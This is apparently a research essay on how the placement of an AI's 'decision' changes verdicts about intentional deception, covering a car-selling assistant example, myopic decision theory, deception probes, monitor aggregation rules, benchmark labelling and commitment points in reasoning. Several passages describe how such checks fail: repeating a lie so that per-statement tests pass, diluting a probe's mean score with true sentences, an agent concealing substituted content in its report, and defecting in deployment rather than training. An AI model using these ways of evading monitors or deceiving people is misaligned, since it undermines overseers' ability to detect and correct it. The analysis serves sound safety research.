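$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here *v*\* is the best achievable average reward, which is 0.5. *C* measures how well the training data cover the possible actions and equals 1. ε is the error from limited data, which is 0 in this example, and ε_approx is the average squared error of the best available prediction.

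If the boundary lies where A and B still look different, the prediction is off by 0.5 in each, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. If the boundary lies after a step that makes A and B look the same, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, so the prediction is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both cases. Jiang also gives a different analysis that uses only averages over data the learner could collect, and it guarantees 0.5 wherever the boundary lies.

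A given policy's reward from the start of an episode does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can measure it by running the policy. However, the best policy and its reward do depend on the boundary. The definition of intention compares the agent's actual policy with alternatives, and moving the boundary changes those alternatives without changing how the agent behaves.

What an agent observes can also change its reasons for earlier choices. Suppose a player's early moves determine its probability of winning, which is always at least 0.5. Jiang rewrites the ending so that the player reaches one of two rooms, each with the same two buttons. Button 1 wins in the first room and button 2 wins in the second, and the player reaches the first room with the original probability of winning. A player who cannot tell the rooms apart presses button 1, so it has good reason to make the first room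 more likely. If it can tell them apart, it always wins, so its early moves can be arbitrary. Jiang concludes that demonstrations from a player who can tell the rooms apart can be useless for training one who cannot.

Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a car-selling assistant that learns to order inspections can observe a fault it previously had to guess at.

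### The car sale without the observation

In the original car sale, the assistant observed the car's condition and chose its message. Suppose instead that the inspection report is in the prompt, but information about the fault doesn't reach the position where the network writes its answer until layer 12. A modeller places the decision at that position in layer 10, where the activation has two possible values, one that makes the later layers write "sound" and one that makes them write "faulty". The activation can't depend on the fault, so the assistant can only always say "sound" or always say "faulty", and neither policy is honest because the message doesn't depend on the car's condition.

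The assistant still says "sound" every time and earns 1. Its only alternative is to say "faulty" every time, which earns 0. Relative to that policy, it intentionally causes every sale, as in the original example. Fixing the sale for faulty cars only would raise the alternative's earnings to 0.1, and fixing it for sound cars only would raise them to 0.9, so the modeller has to fix both to reach 1. The conclusion that singled out the faulty car depended on comparing the assistant's policy with the honest one, which is no longer available.

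The buyer still counts as deceived when the car is faulty. The buyer falsely believes that the car is sound, and the definition, as Sahbane and colleagues state it, requires only that the assistant not share this belief. The assistant counts as believing the car is sound if it would have said something else after observing the fault. An assistant that wants only sales would have said "sound" anyway, so it does not share the belief. An honest mistake therefore does not count as deception under this definition. But the definition no longer distinguishes an assistant that observed the fault and lied from one that did not know or care whether the car was faulty.

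Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the assessment. Both assistants leave the buyer with the same faulty car, and a developer has reason to fix both. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech meant to influence an audience without regard for its truth, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of a language model's indifference to truth. The index is low both when a model's claims follow its beliefs and when they systematically contradict them, because in both cases the claims depend on the beliefs. The car-selling assistant is indifferent in Frankfurt's sense even when it observes the fault, because it says "sound" whether or not there is a fault.

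A stricter standard does separate the two cases. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if any of the following holds:

- The text before the reply contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call.
- The model says it when the experimenters remove a pressure to say the opposite.
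- The model could have done well in training only by coming to believe it.

One experiment compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was a lie for one and true for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe on the activations distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995.

By the first of these criteria, the car-selling assistant believes that the car is faulty, because the inspection report is in its prompt. It therefore says something it knows is false when it calls the car "sound". It seemed not to know about the fault only because the modeller placed the decision at layer 10, inside the network. Without the report, it would not have known, no matter where the modeller placed the decision.

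Placing the decision early doesn't always remove the honest policy. The activation at layer 10 might have a third value that makes the later layers report whatever they detect, so the assistant could choose honesty before learning about the fault. With this choice as the reference, the assistant intentionally causes only the sale of the faulty car, as in the original version. A modeller therefore has to check both what information reaches the decision and what the later layers can do.

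### Random draws and the boundary

The boundary also determines whether the random draw of a word belongs to the agent or to its environment. Suppose an assistant always describes sound cars correctly, but gives "sound" a probability of 0.05 when a car is faulty. We can represent the draw for a faulty car as a number from 1 to 20, where 1 produces "sound". The assistant's expected utility is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905.

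If the decision is the emitted word, the draw is an input to the assistant's policy and serves as the private random seed that Ward and colleagues allow. The honest reference policy ignores the seed and earns 0.9. If we fix the outcome so that a faulty car is sold on draw 1, the honest policy earns 0.905, so the assistant intentionally causes that sale and deceives the buyer.

If the decision is the probability distribution over words, the draw happens afterwards, in the environment. The honest alternative is then a distribution that gives "sound" a probability of 0 for faulty cars. It earns 0.9, and fixing the sale on draw 1 raises this to 0.905, so moving the draw makes no difference.

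Suppose the software that draws the words makes errors, so "sound" has a probability of at least 0.05 whatever distribution the assistant chooses. Draw 1 then produces "sound" under every available policy, and the buyer buys. An agent never intentionally causes an outcome it cannot influence. In Ward and colleagues' example, a recommender system benefits when a user falls asleep with the app running, but doesn't intend this. Likewise, the car-selling assistant doesn't intentionally cause the sale on draw 1, and it doesn't deceive the buyer.

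But if the decision is the emitted word, the model still contains a policy that outputs "faulty" on every draw, so the sale remains intentional. The table shows whether the assistant intentionally causes the sale of a faulty car on draw 1.

| Decision variable | "Sound" can have probability 0 | "Sound" always has probability 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Emitted word | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution over words | Yes | No |

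Treating the word as the decision means treating the network and the sampling software as one agent, which is reasonable if the same developer controls both. But a network computes its probabilities without access to the random draw that selects the word. A policy that takes the draw as input could call a faulty car "sound" on exactly the draws where doing so is to its advantage.

Jiang describes an extreme version of this advantage, called "boundary 0". Any problem can be rewritten so that all its random draws happen at the start and become part of the starting situation. For a simulated game, this is roughly what happens when a researcher copies the computer's memory, including its random-number generator. An agent that observed the whole starting situation would know every chance event in advance. Jiang warns that some learning methods would in effect compare a real learner with such an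 agent.

In an intermediate case, an assistant might give "sound" a probability of 0.20 when the lowest it can choose is 0.05. Suppose it calls a faulty car "sound" on draws 1 to 4, but would do so only on draw 1 under the lowest distribution. The assistant earns 0.92, compared with 0.905 under the lowest distribution. Fixing the sale on draws 2 to 4 removes this difference, so the assistant intentionally causes the sale on those three draws but not on draw 1.

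This result depends on an assumption about the sampling software. If the lowest distribution produced its false "sound" on draw 20 instead of draw 1, fixing any three of the four draws would close the gap, and the assistant would intentionally cause the sale on all four. Each word has the same probability in both versions, so ordinary output records cannot show which version is running. The difference of 0.15 between the two probabilities is also the same in both versions, so it is better to report that difference than a verdict on one draw.

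### The translation test

Ward and colleagues' least convincing test of GPT-4 also depends on what the model observed. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and GPT-4 translates it. The experimenters then repeat the request and add "I already know how to make C-4", and GPT-4 refuses.

The behavioural definition, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user how to make C-4, because GPT-4 changed its behaviour when given the added sentence, which was supposed to guarantee that the user had this knowledge. Ward and colleagues doubt this conclusion and offer two explanations of what happened.

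GPT-4 observed the French instructions but may not have inferred that they were for an explosive. Ward and colleagues compare this with a story about Louis, who plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he nervously loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. The added sentence supplied this information about the instructions, so it changed what GPT-4 knew as well as fixing an outcome.

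Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the subject from the start. OpenAI trained it to be helpful and harmless, and the explicit mention of C-4 may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of helping. Ward and colleagues say that, in that case, GPT-4 may have taught the user intentionally. But if it intended only to provide a translation, the user's new knowledge was a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car when Bob burned down his garage.

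A model can recognise harm and still comply. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied a multilingual model that often complied with harmful requests in Indian languages when it would have refused them in English. Its middle layers registered the harm in every language tested, and its late layers produced the refusals. A modeller would therefore count the harm as observed if they placed the decision in the late layers, but not if they placed it in the earliest ones. The finding makes it more plausible that GPT-4 recognised the instructions, but it is weak evidence about a different model translating French.

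Researchers could test whether the name C-4 alone was enough to cause a refusal by using a control prompt that mentioned C-4 without claiming that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the original result would be no evidence that it intended to teach the user. The control would not show whether GPT-4 had already recognised the subject, because it could refuse either way. To find out, researchers would have to examine GPT-4's activations while it was translating, which they cannot do without access to its weights.

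## When token-by-token and whole-episode verdicts disagree

Splitting a decision into smaller ones can change a verdict about intention, even in an example with only two statements. This may surprise a modeller, because a 200-token reply has the same text and earns the assistant the same reward whether the modeller treats it as one decision or 200. A theorem supports the expectation that splitting makes no difference to rewards.

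### Splitting an action keeps its value

Catt, Hutter and Veness (2021) proved the theorem about rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation*. In their main example, a chess-playing agent chooses bits, and a decoder translates the string of bits into a move. The decoder relies on a model trained on grandmaster games and gives shorter strings to more likely moves. In one common opening, the string 10 stands for the standard reply a6, while the illogical move Nh6 takes 15 bits. The agent adds bits until the decoded text contains a symbol that ends the move, and the move is then played on the board. Until that point, the reward is 0 and the board stays the same.

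Since nothing outside the agent happens between bits, the bit that completes a move has the same expected future reward as the move itself. An earlier bit is worth the average value of the moves that could still follow, weighted by how often the agent makes each one from that point. The same applies to words. If an assistant that has written "The car is" continues with "sound", worth 1, nine times in ten, and otherwise with "faulty", worth 0, those three words are worth 0.9.

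Catt and colleagues use bits for simplicity, but any finite set of symbols will do. The small actions can therefore be a language model's tokens, with the end token marking a complete reply. The result requires that the buyer not react until the reply is complete and that the modeller not count each token as a delay. Many reinforcement-learning systems discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 at the end of a reply is worth 0.82 at the start if the reply has 20 tokens, but only 0.13 if it has 200. Catt and colleagues keep the timing of the original problem, and note that a general translation of discounts into the split version would need discounts that depend on the agent's history.

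Splitting an action into smaller ones can also leave the agent with almost nothing to decide at each small step. If the agent tosses a fair coin for each bit, it plays a6 about one time in four and Nh6 about one time in 33,000, because the decoder makes sensible moves more likely. A modeller who marked the bits as decisions would find no preference in them, although the agent plays reasonable chess.

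### A lie told twice

Suppose that the assistant in the car sale now makes two statements about each car instead of sending one message. Each statement is either "sound" or "faulty", and the buyer buys if either is "sound". As before, one car in ten is faulty, the assistant observes each car's condition, and it gains 1 for each sale. It says "sound" twice about every car, so it always makes the sale and earns 1 per car.

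We first treat the two statements as one decision, which gives the same verdict as in the original sale. Relative to the honest alternative of saying "faulty" both times when the car is faulty, the assistant intentionally causes the sale of the faulty car and deceives the buyer.

To judge the first statement alone, we hold the second fixed at "sound". If the assistant had said "faulty" first, the buyer would still have heard "sound" afterwards and bought the car. The honest first statement already earns 1, which leaves no outcome to guarantee. The assistant therefore does not intentionally cause the sale with its first statement. The same calculation gives the same result for the second statement when we hold the first fixed.

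Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision must be an actual cause, in the agent's own model of the world, of anything the agent intentionally causes. A corollary gives the general rule that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where that outcome is the same under every policy the agent could follow.

The corollary corrects an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent could intend a lucky outcome that it had no way to influence. This correction is sensible, but under it neither half of the message in the repeated lie counts as intentionally deceptive, even though the whole message deceives the buyer. The table shows why this happens.

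| First statement | Second statement | Does the buyer buy the faulty car? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | "Sound" | Yes |
| "Sound" | "Faulty" | Yes |
| "Faulty" | "Sound" | Yes |
| "Faulty" | "Faulty" | No |

The sale is lost only in the last row, where both of the assistant's statements are changed. A modeller who changes one statement and keeps the other never reaches that row. The two versions give the same rewards, as the theorem requires, because each row has the same value whether the assistant chooses it in one step or two. Their verdicts differ because they compare the assistant's conduct with different alternatives. A similar puzzle arises when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, since neither throw alone made a difference.

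The problem comes from redundancy. If the buyer bought only when both statements were "sound", changing either one would lose the sale, and the assistant would intentionally cause the sale with each statement.

This matters to a developer who wants to screen out deceptive policies. If the developer ran Sahbane and colleagues' program with each statement as a separate decision, an assistant that told each lie once would fail, but it would pass if it told every lie twice. Training against this check would therefore reward repeating lies.

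### Letting later statements vary

One fix is to let later statements change along with the one being judged. The alternative to the first statement is then to say "faulty" and continue honestly, which loses the sale. The assistant therefore intentionally causes the sale with its first statement. By the second statement, the buyer has already heard "sound" and will buy the car no matter what the assistant says next, so the second statement is still not counted as intentionally causing the sale.

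| What the modeller judges | Buyer needs one "sound" | Buyer needs two |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements as one decision | Intended | Intended |
| First statement, second held fixed | Not intended | Intended |
| Second statement, first held fixed | Not intended | Intended |
| First statement, second free to change | Intended | Intended |

The repair works only if the assistant's rule for the second statement can change, as well as its words. The assistant's actual rule is to say "sound" whatever it said before. If the modeller changes the first statement to "faulty" and lets that rule run, the second statement is still "sound" and the sale still happens. The values in the theorem by Catt and colleagues also assume that the agent continues with its current policy.

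The second lie has the same words and the same audience as the first, but it does not count as intentionally causing the sale. That verdict is reasonable if the second statement makes no difference, but real buyers sometimes miss things. Suppose the buyer hears each statement with probability 0.9, independently, and buys after hearing at least one "sound". Saying "sound" twice sells 99% of faulty cars, while saying it only the first time sells 90%. The second statement makes a difference when the buyer misses the first and hears the second, which happens for 9% of faulty cars. In those settings, which account for about one in eleven of its faulty-car sales, the assistant intentionally causes the sale with its second statement.

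A modeller could also look for the smallest *group* of statements whose joint change would lose the sale. In the original example, this group contains both statements, so neither is missed. The search is difficult because the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 1,023 for ten statements to about 10⁶⁰ for 200 tokens.

### Agents that ignore their own later choices

Holding the second statement fixed means treating the assistant as unable to influence its own later words. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes deliberately building AI systems that reason this way. LCDT is a version of causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best causal consequences. An LCDT agent works from a causal graph in which somebody has marked the decisions. Before it chooses, it removes the last arrow on every path from its choice to any other decision, including its own later ones. It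 then replaces each of those decisions with a fixed guess, called a prior. This is meant to remove incentives for long-term deception.

One test is a game in which the agent earns a reward in each round for matching a human's choice. If the agent fails to match in every round before the last, the human copies it in the last round, where a match is worth enough to make up for the failures. Otherwise, the human chooses at random in the last round. An agent that plans the whole game fails the early rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that its early choices cannot affect the human's final one, so it matches the human in every round before the last and can only guess in the last. A variant that lets the agent consider influence through one intermediate decision also fails on purpose.

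In the car sale, an LCDT assistant would also remove the arrow to the buyer's purchase, because that purchase is a decision. In its model of the world, nothing it says then affects the sale. Intention depends on the agent's own model, so the corollary clears this assistant even if it makes only one statement. That verdict is correct for a system that reasons this way, but it doesn't carry over to a model that can plan a rhyme before writing the line.

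Suppose instead that a modeller cuts only the arrow to the second statement and leaves the buyer responsive. The verdict then depends on *p*, the assumed prior probability that the second statement about a faulty car is "sound". Saying "faulty" first loses the sale with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is 1, the assistant does not intentionally cause any sale with its first statement. If *p* is 0.5, it intentionally causes the sale of half the faulty cars. The LCDT proposal leaves open how an agent should compute this prior, and one commenter asks whether it may take earlier events into account.

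LCDT also has a practical drawback. Its agents would not even ask a person to open a door, because they would assume that asking has no effect. The safeguard depends on marking decisions correctly. If a modeller represents a person as a mechanism with no decision inside it, the arrow to that person stays, and nothing in LCDT discourages the agent from deceiving them.

### One player or several

Game theorists face a similar choice when one player moves more than once. They can treat the player as choosing a plan for every situation at the start, called a strategy, or they can treat each move as made by a separate player with the same payoffs.

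Separate players can miss an opportunity that a single planner would take. Suppose the assistant starts out honest with the buyer who needs to hear "sound" twice. Changing one statement about a faulty car to "sound" gains nothing, so if a separate player controls each statement, neither has a reason to lie. A single player who controls both statements can change both and make the sale. An assessor who examined each statement separately would therefore underestimate the assistant's incentive to lie.

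The distinction becomes harder to handle under *imperfect recall*, when a player forgets what it did or knew earlier. Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future research, citing work on imperfect recall. A language model can normally read everything it has written so far, but imperfect recall can arise when software cuts old messages from a long conversation or when two copies of an assistant answer the same buyer.

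The LCDT proposal includes an example of imperfect recall based on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a driver who cannot tell which junction he has reached. In the smallest version, an AI system passes through a training stage and then a deployment stage without knowing which one it is in. If it defects in training, it earns 1 and the game ends. If it cooperates, it continues to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0.

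If the system chooses a full strategy of defecting with probability *p* at each stage, its expected payoff is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\,p \cdot 4 = 5p - 4p^2$$

This is highest at *p* = 5/8, where it is about 1.56. (The proposal gives 1/3, which is the answer for the original driver's payoffs.)

Each stage can also be treated as a separate player who assumes that the other defects with probability 5/8. The system always reaches training and reaches deployment with probability 3/8. A player who weights the stages by how often the system visits them therefore believes it is in training with probability 8/11. Defecting has an expected payoff of 8/11 × 1 + 3/11 × 4 = 20/11, and cooperating has the same payoff, 8/11 × 5/8 × 4 = 20/11.

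The same behavior again gets different verdicts for a single stage and for the full strategy. Cooperating and defecting are equally good at a single stage, so a player who defects there intends nothing relative to cooperating. But the full strategy of defecting with probability 5/8 does aim at a payoff relative to always cooperating, which earns 0.

Forgetting can also make the verdicts agree. Suppose two copies of the car-selling assistant follow the same rule to answer the buyer, one by email and one by chat, and neither sees the other's message. If a modeller changes the rule so that the copies call faulty cars "faulty", both messages change and the sale is lost. The assistant therefore intentionally causes the sale through the shared rule, although changing either message alone would not have prevented it.

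### Combining token scores

This problem arises in practice with deception probes. A probe can score every token, but a monitor usually needs one score for a whole reply or run. Suppose that in a 200-token answer, 5 tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The mean is (5 × 0.9 + 195 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.12, and the maximum is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, a monitor would raise an alarm if it used the maximum but not if it used the mean.

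*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers six rules for combining token scores: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight, an average with weights learned in training, and the highest average over any short stretch of text. The table applies five of them to this answer and to an honest answer in which one token scores 0.9 by chance.

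| Rule | Five high tokens in a row | Five high tokens far apart | One stray high token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Average weighted by exponentiated score | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Last token, if it is not a high one | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The maximum token score catches a short lie in a long answer, but a stray high score on a harmless token raises it just as much, and longer answers are more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in 1,000 scores 0.9 by chance, an honest 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 2,000-token answer has an 86% chance. The mean can miss a short lie, because an assistant can lower it by surrounding a false sentence with true ones.

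None of these rules reproduces the verdicts about the repeated lie. A probe reads activations and does not compare the assistant's statements with alternatives. It could give both "sound" statements high scores, even though changing either one alone would not affect the sale.

### What the choice does to error rates

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared several rules for which tokens a probe reads, using Llama-3.1-8B. They trained deception probes on simple facts and tested them on lies in quite different situations. A logistic-regression probe, the kind that most deception studies use, had an AUC of 0.722 when it averaged over tokens and 0.571 when it read only the last one. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activation, reached 0.696 on the last token. The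 drop in AUC from reading only the last token therefore depended on the type of probe.

For sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim, the last token worked best. The replies used a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in" followed by a country, so honest and sycophantic replies differed mainly at the end. Averaging over all the tokens diluted that difference. Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the best rule depends on where the evidence lies in the text.

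*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that taking the maximum probe score across tokens was worse than using the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUC for truthfulness. However, the researchers had fitted these probes only to last tokens. The result therefore shows that a probe fitted at one position can do worse when it scores every position, but not how well the maximum would work for a probe trained on all positions.

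*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the maximum in long texts. Probes with learned weights raised too many alarms on long inputs. The researchers replaced the weighted average with the highest token score for each of the probe's components, so that a short harmful passage isn't diluted. They also tried the highest weighted average over ten tokens.

Reading a longer stretch can help even without a fixed rule. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes that read one token with probes that combine information across many. When they monitored agents built on Kimi K3 for hidden side tasks, both many-token probes had an AUC of 0.98. Of the one-token probes, a linear one reached 0.89 and a more flexible one reached 0.94. On the other large models, the AUCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of each other.

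Natarajan and colleagues found that, among their 2,000 probes, the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variation in performance on Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. They varied which tokens were averaged, such as the first five or all except the last ten, but did not compare the mean with the maximum. Their result shows that an average is not very sensitive to which tokens it includes, but not whether the choice between mean and maximum matters.

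The false-alarm rate also depends on whether alarms are counted per turn or per run. *AgentDecept* scores each run by its highest-scoring token, but sets the threshold by the proportion of harmless turns that trigger an alarm. Its runs average 16 turns. The last column below estimates how many harmless runs would trigger at least one alarm if alarms in different turns were independent.

| False alarms per harmless turn | Runs with falsification caught | Harmless 16-turn runs with an alarm |
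|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

Alarms within a run probably occur together, which would lower the figures in the last column. Still, an operator who has to investigate whole runs could face far more false alarms than the rate per turn suggests. Combining several probes also increases the chance of a false alarm. *AgentDecept* also tested a detector that raises an alarm if any of three probes, for falsification, concealment or evasive wording, crosses its threshold. At a false alarm rate of 2% per harmless turn, it caught only 35.9% of deceptive runs, probably because each probe needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined rate that low.

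### How benchmarks label a run

A detector's error rate also depends on what the benchmark counts as a deceptive example. Hollinsworth and colleagues label a transcript as containing a knowing falsehood if the final reply includes at least one statement that the model believes is false. This resembles taking the maximum score across tokens, since true statements elsewhere in the reply don't change the label.

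*AgentDecept* labels individual events by turn, then classifies a run as deceptive if it contains a misleading event that the agent did not later correct. It also tracks what the agent could have known. If the agent runs a command in turn 5, the result counts as known only from turn 6, so a wrong prediction in turn 5 is not a lie about the result. In causal influence model terms, each turn has its own observation variables.

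Some deception can't be labeled at any single token. In one *AgentDecept* task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to send a resignation letter, but the file was empty. It wrote replacement content, attached that, and didn't mention this in its final report. Every sentence in such a report can be true, so a judge can identify the concealment only by comparing the report with what the agent did several turns earlier.

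The usual training recipe for deception probes labels the instructions rather than the reply. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often this label agrees with whether the model actually lied. When both kinds of instruction are equally common, the rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

where each *d* is the proportion of replies that are lies under that instruction. If a model lies in 5% of replies when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive, the labels agree 77.5% of the time. In the study's own game, probes trained on the instruction label did not rank the model's actual lies consistently. They could even tell the two instructions apart from inserted replies that made no claim about the value in question, so a high AUC on that label does not show that a probe detects lying.

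## When a model commits to a deceptive answer

Experiments might settle where the decision belongs. If a model might still be honest before a certain sentence in its written reasoning but would almost certainly lie after it, that sentence would be a natural place for the decision. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava searched for such sentences in 100,000 samples of reasoning, half of which ended in deception.

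### Resampling from a fixed prefix

Merrill and Srivastava cut off a model's reasoning after a given sentence and have the model continue 50 times from the text up to that point, called the *prefix*. The share of continuations that end deceptively estimates how likely the model was to deceive at that point. Suppose a car seller's reasoning leads to deception in 12 of 50 continuations after sentence 20, and in 36 of 50 after sentence 21. The estimate rises from 0.24 to 0.72.

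A sentence counts as a commitment point for deception if the deception rate rises by more than 0.3 across it, and for honesty if the rate falls by more than 0.3. With 50 continuations, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most about 0.1, so the threshold is roughly three standard errors. Resampling after every sentence would take a lot of compute, so a search program finds roughly where the rate passes 0.5 and then concentrates on the stretch with the largest rise. It tests only 14 or 15 prefixes in each piece of reasoning, but the search still took 94 million continuations in total.

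The models acted in five settings, and a program could determine from the facts of each setting whether a model had deceived the other party.

| Setting | What the model privately knows | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Its own hand | Playing a face-down card that does not match the announced rank |
| Maze guide | The shortest route | Recommending a step off the shortest route |
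| Investment advice | Each product's return, risk and commission | Recommending the product that pays the highest commission and is worst for the client |
| Used-car sale | The car's defects | Choosing to conceal the defect the buyer asks about |
| Job-offer negotiation | Its real outside offers | Claiming a higher offer from another employer |

The prompts contain no instruction to deceive, but they give the model an incentive to do so. The guide, for example, earns more the longer the other player stays in the maze. Three of the four models are small versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each model in each setting, the dataset contains 2,500 deceptive runs and 2,500 honest ones, in pairs that began from the same situation.

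### Most deceptive runs have no sharp jump

| Model | Deceptive runs with a jump towards deception | Average position of the first such jump | Honest runs with a jump towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

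Jumps towards deception usually come in the second half of the reasoning, but about 65% of the deceptive runs have no such jump. The share ranges from 2.0% for Qwen-14B in the job negotiation to 81.8% for Qwen-7B in the maze.

When there is a jump, people can usually see it in the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed paid readers the reasoning up to the marked sentence, either with or without that sentence, and asked what the model would do. By majority vote, readers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases without the sentence and 78.7% with it. They asked other readers to mark the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. These readers saw no clear decision in 34.2% of responses, but when they chose a sentence, the majority choice matched the program's 96.8% of the time. All the examples in the prediction test ended deceptively, so it does not measure how often readers would wrongly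 suspect deception in an honest run.

Readers do much worse when the text stops before the decision appears. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B reason about dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. They cut off the reasoning just before it revealed the choice and asked another model to predict the choice. That model correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is about chance. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

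### What a jump measures

A run can end deceptively without a jump for several reasons. The invented rates below show four possibilities, each with five sentences of reasoning.

| How the run came to be deceptive | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled before the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Gradual build-up | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
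| One decisive sentence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Unlikely draw in the final answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Only the run with one decisive sentence has a commitment point. The dataset also leaves out the most settled cases, because Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations where they had seen the model both deceive and act honestly.

The difference between the deceptive and honest runs suggests that some models lean towards deception or honesty from the start. If the rate is 0.8 before any reasoning, a deceptive run can rise by only 0.2 unless it falls first, while an honest run has to fall by 0.8. We would then expect few jumps towards deception and many towards honesty, as with gpt-oss-20b. Three of the four models show the same pattern in the job negotiation, where 2% to 7% of deceptive runs and 64% to 82% of honest runs contain a jump.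 Qwen-7B shows the opposite pattern in the maze, where 81.8% of deceptive runs and 1.6% of honest runs contain a jump, perhaps because it starts out inclined to give good directions.

A jump also depends on chance. The rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after every sentence the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the rate is 0.3, and the model has a 25% chance of writing a sentence that raises it to 0.9. The other possible sentences must then lower it to 0.1 on average, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. A jump therefore marks a place where the random choice of words changed the rate a lot. A seller certain to lie whenever lying was profitable would have a rate of 1 throughout, so it would have no commitment point, although it would be the clearest case of a policy of deception.

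A jump doesn't have to be final. A rise in the probability of a deceptive answer from 0.10 to 0.45 counts as a commitment point, even though most continuations would still be honest.

### Patching the marked sentence

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether particular *attention heads*, the units within each layer that gather information from earlier positions in the text, produce the deceptive sentence. For each commitment point, they took the deceptive sentence and an honest one that the model had written from the same prefix. They then replaced the activations of selected heads during the deceptive sentence with those from the honest one, and measured how much less probable the deceptive wording became.

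They selected the heads using Bluff alone, then tested the same heads in the other settings. The table gives the average reduction in the probability of each token of the deceptive sentence in those settings.

| Model | Share of heads patched | Honest activations | Deceptive activations from unrelated runs | Honest activations in random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 4.1% | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
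| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 3.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.8% | 30.7% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.3% | 77.3% | 69.1% | 28.8% |

In the two Qwen models, honest activations had more than twice the effect of deceptive ones from unrelated runs, so the selected heads carry something that distinguishes honest from deceptive sentences in several settings. In gpt-oss-20b, the unrelated deceptive activations had almost as much effect as the honest ones, so most of the reduction may come simply from disrupting the heads.

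The measure covers only one exact sentence, and a model that can no longer write that sentence may still deceive in other words. Merrill and Srivastava found a smaller effect when they tested behaviour. Steering Qwen-7B towards honesty for 50 tokens, starting just before the marked sentence, reduced the average rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. They chose a brief intervention, and the model could return to deception afterwards.

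They also tested whether classifiers trained on four settings could predict commitment points in the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54, about chance, because models express the choice differently in each setting ("commission" in investment advice, "lying" in Bluff). Classifiers that combined activations with measures of where the model's attention went reached 0.70 to 0.76. The internal signs of commitment therefore generalize across settings better than the wording does, but not well enough to locate the decision reliably.

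### When the choice settles and when the text states it

A model may also favour an answer well before it writes it down. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at up to 80 points in its reasoning about each move in a grid world and forced it to choose a direction. They call the action settled once this forced choice no longer changes. They treat the move as announced at the first concluding sentence that names the eventual move, provided no later sentence names a different one.

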